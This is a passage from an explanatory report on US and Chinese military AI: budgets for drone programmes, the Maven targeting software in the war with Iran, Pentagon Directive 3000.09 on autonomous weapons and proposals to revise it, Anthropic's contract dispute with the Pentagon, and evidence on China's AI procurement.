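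In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed another way to pay for drones. It moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the ordinary budget, according to *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of its bill. It provided $6.2 billion for drone and counter-drone systems, including another $3 billion for the DAWG. If that $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion the Pentagon requested, as the wording suggests, the DAWG would have $4 billion, about 7% of what the Pentagon wanted. The committee spread the drone money across the military services, so the DAWG might not control all of it.

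The senators argued in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that companies invest in new factories when they can count on orders year after year, which a one-off sum does not promise. They also pointed out that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. That is some evidence against the need for $53.6 billion at once, but the 2025 law gave the Pentagon until fiscal 2029 to commit the funds, and the Pentagon may have had good reasons to wait.

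The final authorisation bill came out on 8 December. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that it covers $1.15 trillion and leaves out the $350 billion. The bill itself would not supply any money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on test corridors for small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and cheaper alternatives to existing weapons, so Congress is interested in the technology even though the DAWG's budget is unsettled.

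Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Air & Space Forces Magazine predicted in June that they would certainly block a defence reconciliation bill if they won either house, so Republicans have only the last weeks of the old Congress to pass one. If the stopgap runs to 19 March, the new Congress will probably settle the DAWG's budget for the rest of the year, and President Trump will still have to sign it.

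| Stage | Date | Money for the DAWG |
|---|---|---|
| Received for fiscal 2026 | before October 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Pentagon request for fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | $54.6 billion, of which $1 billion in the ordinary budget |
| House Appropriations Committee | June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | November 2026 | an additional $3 billion |
| Full-year money approved for fiscal 2027 | 8 December 2026 | none |

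### From Replicator to the DAWG

The DAWG grew out of Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced in August 2023. She promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops in the Pacific. The Pentagon called them "attritable", meaning commanders could accept losing them. Replicator had a budget of roughly $500 million a year. By its deadline in August 2025, the military had received hundreds of systems instead of thousands.

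Production was slow, and some of the technology the Pentagon hoped to use was unreliable. Reuters reported that during a 2025 Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. Getting drones from different companies to work together was also difficult because each maker had its own control software.

Accounts differ on what happened to Replicator. Breaking Defense reported that the DAWG essentially absorbed it, while Federal Budget IQ described a shift to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, an Army-led organisation for defending against drones. Both accounts can be right, because Replicator had added a counter-drone branch in 2024. The House committee's bill includes $1.4 billion for the task force, more than it includes for the DAWG.

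Hurst called the DAWG a "pathfinder" that tests companies' systems and tells them what to improve, while the military services run many of the programmes. The systems it tests include orchestration tools, the software that lets one operator direct many drones. Replicator needed this kind of software, which would also make a swarm possible.

All of the DAWG's $54.6 billion is in the research and development budget, which is odd for an office that is supposed to get drones to troops quickly. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps to plan the Pentagon's forces and budget, explained that drones now change within weeks, so the military should buy small batches and keep improving them. The military can use research money for that. But the Pentagon rarely uses research money to buy one model in large quantities, so even a fully funded DAWG might not have produced the mass fleet that the Pentagon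 promised under Replicator.

### Drone Dominance and other cheap attack drones

The Pentagon set up the Drone Dominance programme in late 2025 to build a mass fleet of small one-way attack drones, similar to those used in Ukraine. It planned to buy them through four rounds of competition costing about $1 billion in all. In the first round, it planned to order 30,000 drones from 12 companies at $5,000 each, or $150 million. In the last, it planned to order 150,000 from five companies at $2,300 each, or $345 million. In February 2026, military operators began flying the competing drones at Fort Benning in Georgia to choose the first suppliers.

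These numbers are large by American standards, but they were purchasing goals. The funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found that nearly all of the fiscal 2027 request for Drone Dominance depended on reconciliation. If pilots still choose the targets, buying 150,000 drones would not add any of the weapons that the UN and the ICRC want to ban.

American forces have also used a larger and more expensive drone, the LUCAS, which is modelled on Iran's Shahed and costs about $35,000. In the first days of the war with Iran, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it had used the LUCAS in combat for the first time. Drones of this type normally fly to coordinates that planners have entered, and making one cheaply enough to use in large numbers is a different problem from making one that can find a target for itself.

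### The Air Force's uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that fly with crewed fighters and carry missiles or sensors. General Atomics first flew its prototype, the YFQ-42A, in August 2025, and Anduril flew the YFQ-44A that October. Anduril said nobody steered its aircraft with a stick and throttle, even on the first flight. Software flew a planned route and landed the aircraft while a person monitored it.

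The Air Force has talked of buying at least 1,000 uncrewed wingmen to accompany its crewed aircraft, each at roughly a third of the price of an F-35 fighter. That is still thousands of times the price of a Drone Dominance drone.

Their funding is much safer than the DAWG's. The Pentagon asked for $2.58 billion for fiscal 2027, and the committees proposed almost the same, as figures from the Congressional Research Service show:

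| Aircraft | Request | House policy committee | Senate policy committee | House spending committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed wingmen | $2.58bn | $2.44bn | $2.58bn | $2.54bn |
| MQ-25 Stingray | $1.75bn | $1.75bn | $1.75bn | $1.75bn |
| MQ-9 Reaper and similar | $0.77bn | $0.77bn | $0.77bn | $0.80bn |

The House spending committee's figure for the wingmen includes $977 million to buy aircraft, which leaves about $1.6 billion for development. None of this money depends on a budget reconciliation bill. Uncrewed aircraft do not necessarily choose their own targets, as the other two rows show. The MQ-25 is a carrier-based tanker that refuels fighters, and a remote crew flies the Reaper and fires its missiles.

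The wingmen need more autonomy than the Reaper because a fighter pilot cannot fly a second aircraft while flying her own. She might order one to search ahead or stay on her left, and its software would do the flying. Air Force officials have said that a person will decide on the use of weapons. Software that can fly to a good firing position and track an enemy aircraft could already carry out most of an attack, so the only difference between a semi-autonomous wingman and an autonomous one could be whether the software waits for permission to fire. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, governs that choice.

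### Cheap missiles and missiles that find their own targets

The war with Iran used up many expensive missiles, and congressional committees now want cheaper ones as well. The House Appropriations Committee provided $836 million for three types of low-cost missile, including $355 million for the Air Force's Family of Affordable Mass Missiles, a group of cruise missiles. The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted to add $845 million for the same family, according to Defense One. In November, Senate appropriators proposed $1.9 billion for a wider group of new missiles.

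Not all of this should be counted as spending on AI. The committees' summaries give prices and quantities but don't explain how the missiles find their targets, and a cheap cruise missile may simply fly to coordinates. Some of the more advanced missiles have been able to search for targets for years. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, in American service since 2018, uses its own sensors to find a ship and distinguish it from others nearby. The Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile can compare an infrared view of a target on land with a picture stored by planners.

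The Senate committee would provide $1.5 billion for more of these two missiles, the latter in its extended-range version. The anti-ship missile is semi-autonomous if planners assign it a specific warship, and autonomous if they assign it only a class of ships to attack. The Navy would buy the same missile for either use, so a budget line covers both.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon also wants a new headquarters to run its scattered drone projects. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). He argued that Ukraine succeeded less because of any one type of drone than because its system could adapt quickly. The command would therefore bring buyers, engineers and troops closer together, and its commander would hold four-star rank,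 the highest in peacetime.

Senators had proposed something similar in June, in an authorisation bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee said would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted a staff member as saying the command would later hand the job of preparing drone units back to the services. The House version had no such language, according to Federal Budget IQ.

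*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a timetable that Vincent obtained, dated 30 November. Officials planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and begin operations by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the officials wrote that if Congress did not act, Hegseth could delegate the powers he already has. He could probably reorganise a good deal that way, but he could not create a budget. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the start-up money was to come from a reconciliation bill, like most of the DAWG's funding.

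### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, costs much less than the drone programmes. Palantir won a contract for it worth up to $480 million in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Even if the Pentagon spends all of that by 2029, Maven will cost about half of what the Air Force wants for its wingmen in a single year. Maven has probably changed American targeting more than any of the drones, because it is already in wide use.

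The published evidence on Maven's performance is thin and comes mostly from exercises. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024 and found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Bloomberg reported the same year that Maven correctly identified tanks about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for soldiers in the corps, and that its accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. The two results are compatible, since a system can save a staff a lot of time and still recognise vehicles less accurately than they do. The software has probably improved since 2024.

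The United States began its attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026, in what it called Operation Epic Fury. Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools in the campaign to sort through data, and said the tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not say how many targets the software proposed or how long anyone spent checking them.

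The Washington Post went further, citing unnamed people familiar with the system. It reported that Maven, working with the language model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon was by then in a dispute with Claude's maker, Anthropic, over limits on the model's military use. The report is plausible, because decision-support systems like Maven propose and rank targets. But the Pentagon has good reason to keep the details secret, so outsiders cannot easily check the report.

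The most serious allegation is that AI caused the strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Iranian officials said the strike killed more than 160 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces responsible and blamed outdated intelligence, which still treated the school as part of a neighbouring military base. That mistake could have happened without AI. But software that ranks targets from old records will repeat the errors in them, and an officer working through a long list has less time to notice. The preliminary finding does not establish whether Maven put the school on the target list.

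## What do American rules say about human control, and how are they changing?

American policy allows autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon's main rules are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December.

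### The directive's three classes of weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A typical example is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches.

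A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Each group must be a particular one, such as a single formation of enemy tanks. The expert group's chair made the same distinction in Geneva.

That line is hard to apply to targets that move. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search for tanks one by one, they may hit some that were never part of the formation. It is unclear whether they would still be attacking the group the commander chose.

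The definitions also depend partly on intention. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" choose its targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that an operator had to make the final decision to attack. If only a procedure keeps a drone semi-autonomous, a change of orders could make it autonomous. The directive therefore forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon in ways that need senior approval unless the weapon has that approval. In den Bosch's understanding was stricter because it depended only on capability.

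### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive does not define its best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2016 the American mission to the UN described the phrase as deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and where the military uses it. The phrase applies to the weapon's design, which must allow commanders and operators to exercise judgment. A separate clause requires the people who authorise the weapon's use or operate it to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

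Suppose a commander wants to destroy the air-defence radars in a valley. She checks what else is there, decides that the risk to civilians is acceptable and releases ten autonomous drones for twenty minutes. The drones choose which radars to attack, and nobody approves the individual strikes. This could comply with the directive if the drones had passed their tests and reviews. They would also have to stay within the time and area she intended, and break off or ask an operator for instructions if they could not.

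When the Pentagon released its revised directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, Michael Horowitz, who ran the office that oversaw it, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, pointed out that the words "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. They are not in the revised directive either. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having rules, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of these weapons.

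In June 2026, however, a Pentagon official described the policy differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted the official as saying that established policies ensure "a human is always in the loop" when the military makes critical operational decisions. The official added that, according to Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop" whenever the military used autonomous capabilities.

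The first claim may be true, especially if a "critical operational decision" includes the decision to launch. The second is wrong about the directive. A human in the loop normally means someone who must approve an attack, and the directive sets out how officials can authorize weapons that attack without such approval. The Pentagon could still promise to keep a human in the loop, but its own rules don't require it.

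### Tests without a pass mark

Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour. The controls must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the weapon's, show the weapon's status and let a trained operator switch functions on and off. If a weapon uses AI, testers also check that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

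The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires the Pentagon's research chief to oversee work on minimum reliability standards, and it calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as expected. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is sensible for a military, since any weapon can hit the wrong thing, but it leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. A drone that attacked the wrong object 72% of the time, like the one in the earlier invented example, would surely fail. At 5%, whether it passed would depend on the mission and on what the wrong objects were.

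Testing continues after a weapon enters service. When engineers change the software, they must check that the change has not weakened important safety features, and a new mode of operation needs its own tests. This matters especially for drones, because their recognition models need frequent retraining.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval twice. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development starts. The heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before troops receive it. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

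| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a truck its pilot marked, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision | No |
| Supervised gun that protects a base or an uncrewed boat against drones | No |
| Autonomous jammer that disrupts equipment without destroying it | No |
| Attack drone with both a semi-autonomous and an autonomous mode | Yes |
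| Drone that searches an area for any tank | Yes |
| Autonomous weapon that targets people | Yes |

The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on "materiel" (equipment). An autonomous weapon that targets people therefore always needs review, even if it only guards a base. This is the closest the directive comes to the ban the ICRC wants, but the officials can still approve the weapon.

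They can also ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", but the testing rules still apply. The text sets no time limit on the waiver, and in a long war many weapons might qualify as urgent.

It is hard to judge how strict the reviews are in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through them. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but also no direct statement that it had not.

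The directive excludes some technology, including mines, cyber weapons and any system that is not a weapon. Maven is not a weapon, so the directive's rules on testing and review did not apply to it when it helped produce target lists for the war with Iran. The rules did apply to guided weapons that American forces then used.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum says little about what the new version should contain, except that it should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and that it should fit the administration's wider policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

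The same policy requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. A supervised autonomous weapon would meet that definition even if nobody approved its strikes. If the Pentagon applied the definition to each flight, a drone that had lost its radio link might not meet it, because nobody could monitor or correct the drone before impact. That would be awkward, since jamming, which cuts radio links, is one of the main reasons for giving drones autonomy.

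No public report shows that the Pentagon has issued the update, so outsiders can't tell whether it has loosened the review, tightened it or only redrafted the definitions. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline or finished a version without publishing it. The 2023 text still applies unless a new version has taken effect unannounced. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within the same 90 days, so even a published directive might not contain the whole policy.

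### Senator Gallego's objections and the case for speed

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Marine, wrote to Pete Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) worried that a quick rewrite would weaken safeguards and lead to attacks on civilians or American troops. He also thought the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident. An enemy who knew this might try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting the wrong target, since a single incident could damage the American position more than the weapon itself could.

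Gallego asked six questions, including whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory and whether the DAWG had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June, but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after writing. In that interview he also argued that taking people out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war.

The administration argues that it must move quickly because its rivals will not wait. According to the memorandum, they are already using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight, while earlier administrations held back American forces with "undue bureaucracy". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy could be out of date within six months and had to take account of what adversaries were doing. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it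 would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

There is good reason to field counter-drone weapons quickly, but this is a weak argument against the senior review, because the directive already exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and both crewed and uncrewed vehicles against other machines. It also exempts the cheap attack drones that America is trying to buy in bulk, as long as a pilot picks the target. The review mainly affects drones that find their own targets. The Pentagon has not published how long the review takes, so there is no good way to tell whether it causes delays.

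Retesting could be a bigger problem. If an army retrains its drones every few weeks, it needs to check each new version quickly, and a substantial change to the algorithm or the list of targets may also require a new senior review. The Pentagon could test faster by hiring more testers and automating more of the tests, but its 2027 budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

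The new Autonomous Warfare Command will add to the pressure. According to the memo that Vincent obtained, its mission is to help the forces and industry "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed systems and win the "cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost America. The 2023 directive would bind the command, as it does every other part of the Pentagon.

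Horowitz, who knows the directive well and has since left the Pentagon, does not share Gallego's alarm. He thought the military would want reliable weapons whatever the rules were. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Nguyen, argued that an update to the directive was already on the way and made sense because the technology was changing so fast. He saw more continuity than change in the memorandum as a whole, but questioned whether people would trust this White House to apply its own language on accountability.

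### The rules the Senate committee proposed

Five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence authorisation bill that would have put much of Directive 3000.09 into law and added to it. The Pentagon would then have needed Congress to change those rules, whereas it can rewrite a directive on its own. Most of the text came from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Liang reports that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

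The proposed requirements compare with the directive as follows:

| Senate committee's proposal | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Has the same phrase |
| Commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | Makes people responsible for using AI, in different words |
| Operators can supervise the weapon | Does not require this of every autonomous weapon |
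| Operators can intervene or end an attack | Requires clear controls for switching functions off |
| Fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control | Requires the weapon to stop or ask for input if it cannot stay within its limits |
| Controllers receive enough monitoring data | Requires clear feedback on the weapon's status |
| The system records the data and logic behind its choice of targets | Requires auditable technology, but no record of each choice |
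| Use complies with international law, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | Has a similar rule |
| Senior officials review autonomous weapons | Already requires this, with exemptions and a waiver |
| The independent testing office checks that weapons work in realistic conditions | Gives the office a similar role |
| The Pentagon keeps a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Has no such repository |
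| The Pentagon reports incidents and safety testing to Congress | Has no such duty |
| AI may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Has no such rule |
| The military may not use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment | Does not cover planning software |

The records and the repository would probably make the most practical difference. If a drone hit the wrong vehicle, investigators could see what its software had detected and why it had selected that target. Reports of near misses would also help engineers find a fault before it killed anyone. At present Congress has little evidence for checking the Pentagon's claims that its weapons are safe.

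The last rule in the table would apply to decision-support software such as Maven. It would not specify how long an officer must spend reviewing a proposed target or what the review must cover, and NOTUS noted that the bill did not spell out what human judgment would look like. Most of the other requirements describe features of the machine, but a weapon with a reliable stop button could still give its operator only two seconds to use it.

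The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons was narrower than a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, which would also have kept AI out of nuclear targeting. NOTUS reported that the committee's text would stop the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups and individuals in the United States. But Liang found its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

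The House armed services committee took a lighter approach, telling the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues but letting it decide the details. The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which could compare it only with the Senate committee's version. That month, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong rules in the final law.

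It is unclear from the final bill of 8 December whether the Senate's rules survived. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the parts on procurement and research include sections on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and on an alternative route for testing new weapons. No section heading in those two parts mentions human judgment, senior review or a repository of incidents, but such rules could be in a later part of the bill.

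### A reported change to targeting doctrine

The Pentagon may also have changed its rules on how commanders choose targets. The Russian news site Life.ru reported on 26 June that Bloomberg had studied internal Pentagon documents and found a revised targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in future. Such a doctrine could affect the use of Maven more than Directive 3000.09 does, because it covers the targeting work that Maven supports.

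The report is weak evidence, however. It is a second-hand account from a site with Russian state funding, and its headline overstates its summary. According to the headline, the Pentagon is entrusting AI with the choice of targets. According to the summary, AI is playing a more important part in the process, which could simply mean that commanders use it to sort through satellite images.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

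Anthropic sought contractual assurances, which the directive does not provide, that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth had told the Pentagon on 9 January 2026 to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. That would include use in autonomous weapons, since American law does not ban them.

Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to keep a company out of military contracts. NSPM-11 later supported the Pentagon's position on the wider question of control. It directs agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or substantially alter an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible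 AI at the National Security Agency, argued that the memorandum still left open whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what the military may do with a model. Nguyen thought Congress should decide.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still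 stood in mid-November. Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, so neither ruling decides whether the military may put AI in an autonomous weapon.

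## What is China building, and how much can outsiders know?

China publishes its total defence budget, 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion) in 2026, but no figure for military AI. Outsiders have to piece the rest together from procurement records, patents, parades, state television and foreign intelligence. This evidence shows that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are working on all four technologies WION listed. It shows much less clearly how many systems troops have, how well they work and whether any of them choose their own targets.

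### A budget without a figure for AI

China's 2026 defense budget is 7% larger than the previous year's, according to Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026* (2026). *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gives similar increases of 7.2% for both 2024 and 2025.

The true total is probably higher. The US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), estimates that China spent between $304 billion and $377 billion on defence in 2024, when its announced budget was $231 billion. The estimate includes veterans' affairs, provincial security and the People's Armed Police, so some of the difference has little to do with weapons. It also includes defence research, which probably accounts for some of the AI spending. China does not announce what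 it spends on research or procurement. The estimate's range is $73 billion wide, more than the Pentagon's whole request for the DAWG, so the uncertainty could exceed the cost of a very large AI programme.

On 4 December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, that the PLA spent $158 billion on procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. That would be more than two-thirds of China's announced budget, leaving little for the pay, fuel and training of about two million troops. If the estimate is right, China probably spends a good deal more than it announces, unless the consultancy adjusted for lower Chinese prices. The estimate covers all equipment, most of which has little to do with AI.

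### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What outsiders can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | What a unit wanted, and sometimes whom it paid and how much | They leave out classified work and don't show whether the product was any good |
| Patents and research papers | What engineers are working on | Many inventions never become products, and researchers report their own results |
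| Parades and air shows | That a machine exists, or at least a model of it | The organisers want to impress people |
| State media | Which tests and exercises officials want people to know about | Failures seldom appear |
| US government reports | What American officials believe, partly from secret intelligence | Outsiders cannot check the intelligence, and a strong China helps the Pentagon to justify its budget |

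China presented many of its new weapons at a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. *Parsing China's Military Parade* (Exner, 2025) notes that one purpose was to intimidate. The state broadcaster CGTN said in *China showcases unmanned aerial combat weapons* (2025) that the combat drones could "automatically coordinate with one another", but described no test. Another CGTN piece, *China's New Sword* (Peng, 2025), acknowledged that the army had displayed its weapons with "almost no details provided". A researcher at NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, had predicted that the FH-97A stealth drone would appear, but the army showed a redesigned one instead.

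The Pentagon was unimpressed by the AI on display at China's Zhuhai air show in November 2024. It judged that the AI features were either hopes for the future or modest abilities for narrow tasks. The uncrewed systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them a lot of other input. Systems that need this much human input are not autonomous weapons by the usual definition. The assessment is more convincing because the Pentagon has reason to stress the Chinese threat, but the software has probably improved since the show.

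### Who wins the AI contracts

The largest public study of Chinese military AI contracts is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers searched a much larger set of documents for keywords, used language models to sort the results and extract names and prices, and checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including translation software, logistics systems and factory robots as well as drones.

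Only 2,090 of the notices gave a price. These contracts were worth $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The total is roughly 0.1% of China's announced defence budgets for the two years. It is a minimum, because the PLA does not publish its classified contracts, and an order for a missile or an aircraft may include AI that no notice mentions.

An earlier CSET study of contracts from April to November 2020 found that 1.9% involved AI or autonomy, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. The newer study's figure is lower, but McFaul and colleagues only added up published prices, so it doesn't show that spending has fallen. In their data, the number of AI-related awards published by the PLA rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although the study puts it at 16%.

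In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more:

| Type of supplier | Total value | Average contract | Top winner, with number of contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9m | $747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group (90) |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8m | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital (20) |
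| Universities and research institutes | $43.4m | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences (92) |

Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but mostly small ones. McFaul and colleagues avoided calling these companies private because Chinese ownership is often opaque and many of them almost certainly have informal ties to the state. Even so, their success suggests that the PLA now buys from well beyond its traditional arms makers. Each of the three groups won just over 60% of the contracts for which it was a listed bidder. The true success rates are lower because each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders, but the state companies had no obvious advantage.

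The contract titles give some idea of what the PLA bought. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, sold the PLA a translation system and a decision-support system. An institute of China Electronics Technology Group that specialises in command systems won $5.1 million to build a command system for gathering and using large amounts of data. A drone maker belonging to the state missile company won work on the sensors of its Rainbow-4 drone. Harbin Engineering University was to develop software for swarms of underwater drones that keep their own formation.

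### What the PLA has asked for

Requests for proposals, which the army publishes before it chooses a supplier, describe the product in more detail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. None was for a major weapon. Most had small budgets and many had deadlines of three to six months, so military units were probably trying out prototypes. The researchers could not tell how many of the projects produced anything that troops now use.

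Most targeting requests dealt with the early stages of an attack, which are finding, identifying and following an object. Units wanted software to combine satellite, radar and video data, to track ships and to help missiles tell a target from the background. Many requests concerned submarines, which is understandable because American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones.

One unit requested software that could recognise camouflaged people. This is relevant to the ban that the ICRC wants, because a weapon needs a target profile of a person to search for people. But the same software could run on a surveillance drone whose images an officer checks, and it is unclear from the request which use the unit intended.

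These findings are hard to check. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because the material is sensitive.

### Combat drones and uncrewed wingmen

Chinese systems are at very different stages. The table gives the furthest stage that public evidence supports for each, and some may have gone further in secret.

| System | Furthest stage |
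|---|---|
| Wing Loong and Rainbow armed drones | In service |
| Surveillance satellites | In service |
| Divine Eagle surveillance drone | Partly in service |
| Armed robot dogs | Used in exercises |
| Swarm of 200 drones under one soldier | Tested, according to state television |
| Type 076 ship, likely to carry drones | Sea trials, from November 2025 |
| Decision-support tools using DeepSeek | Ordered, with some trials |
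| Software to help missiles recognise targets | Requested |
| New combat drones and wingmen | Shown |
| Large undersea drones | Shown |
| P60 ground vehicle | Shown |

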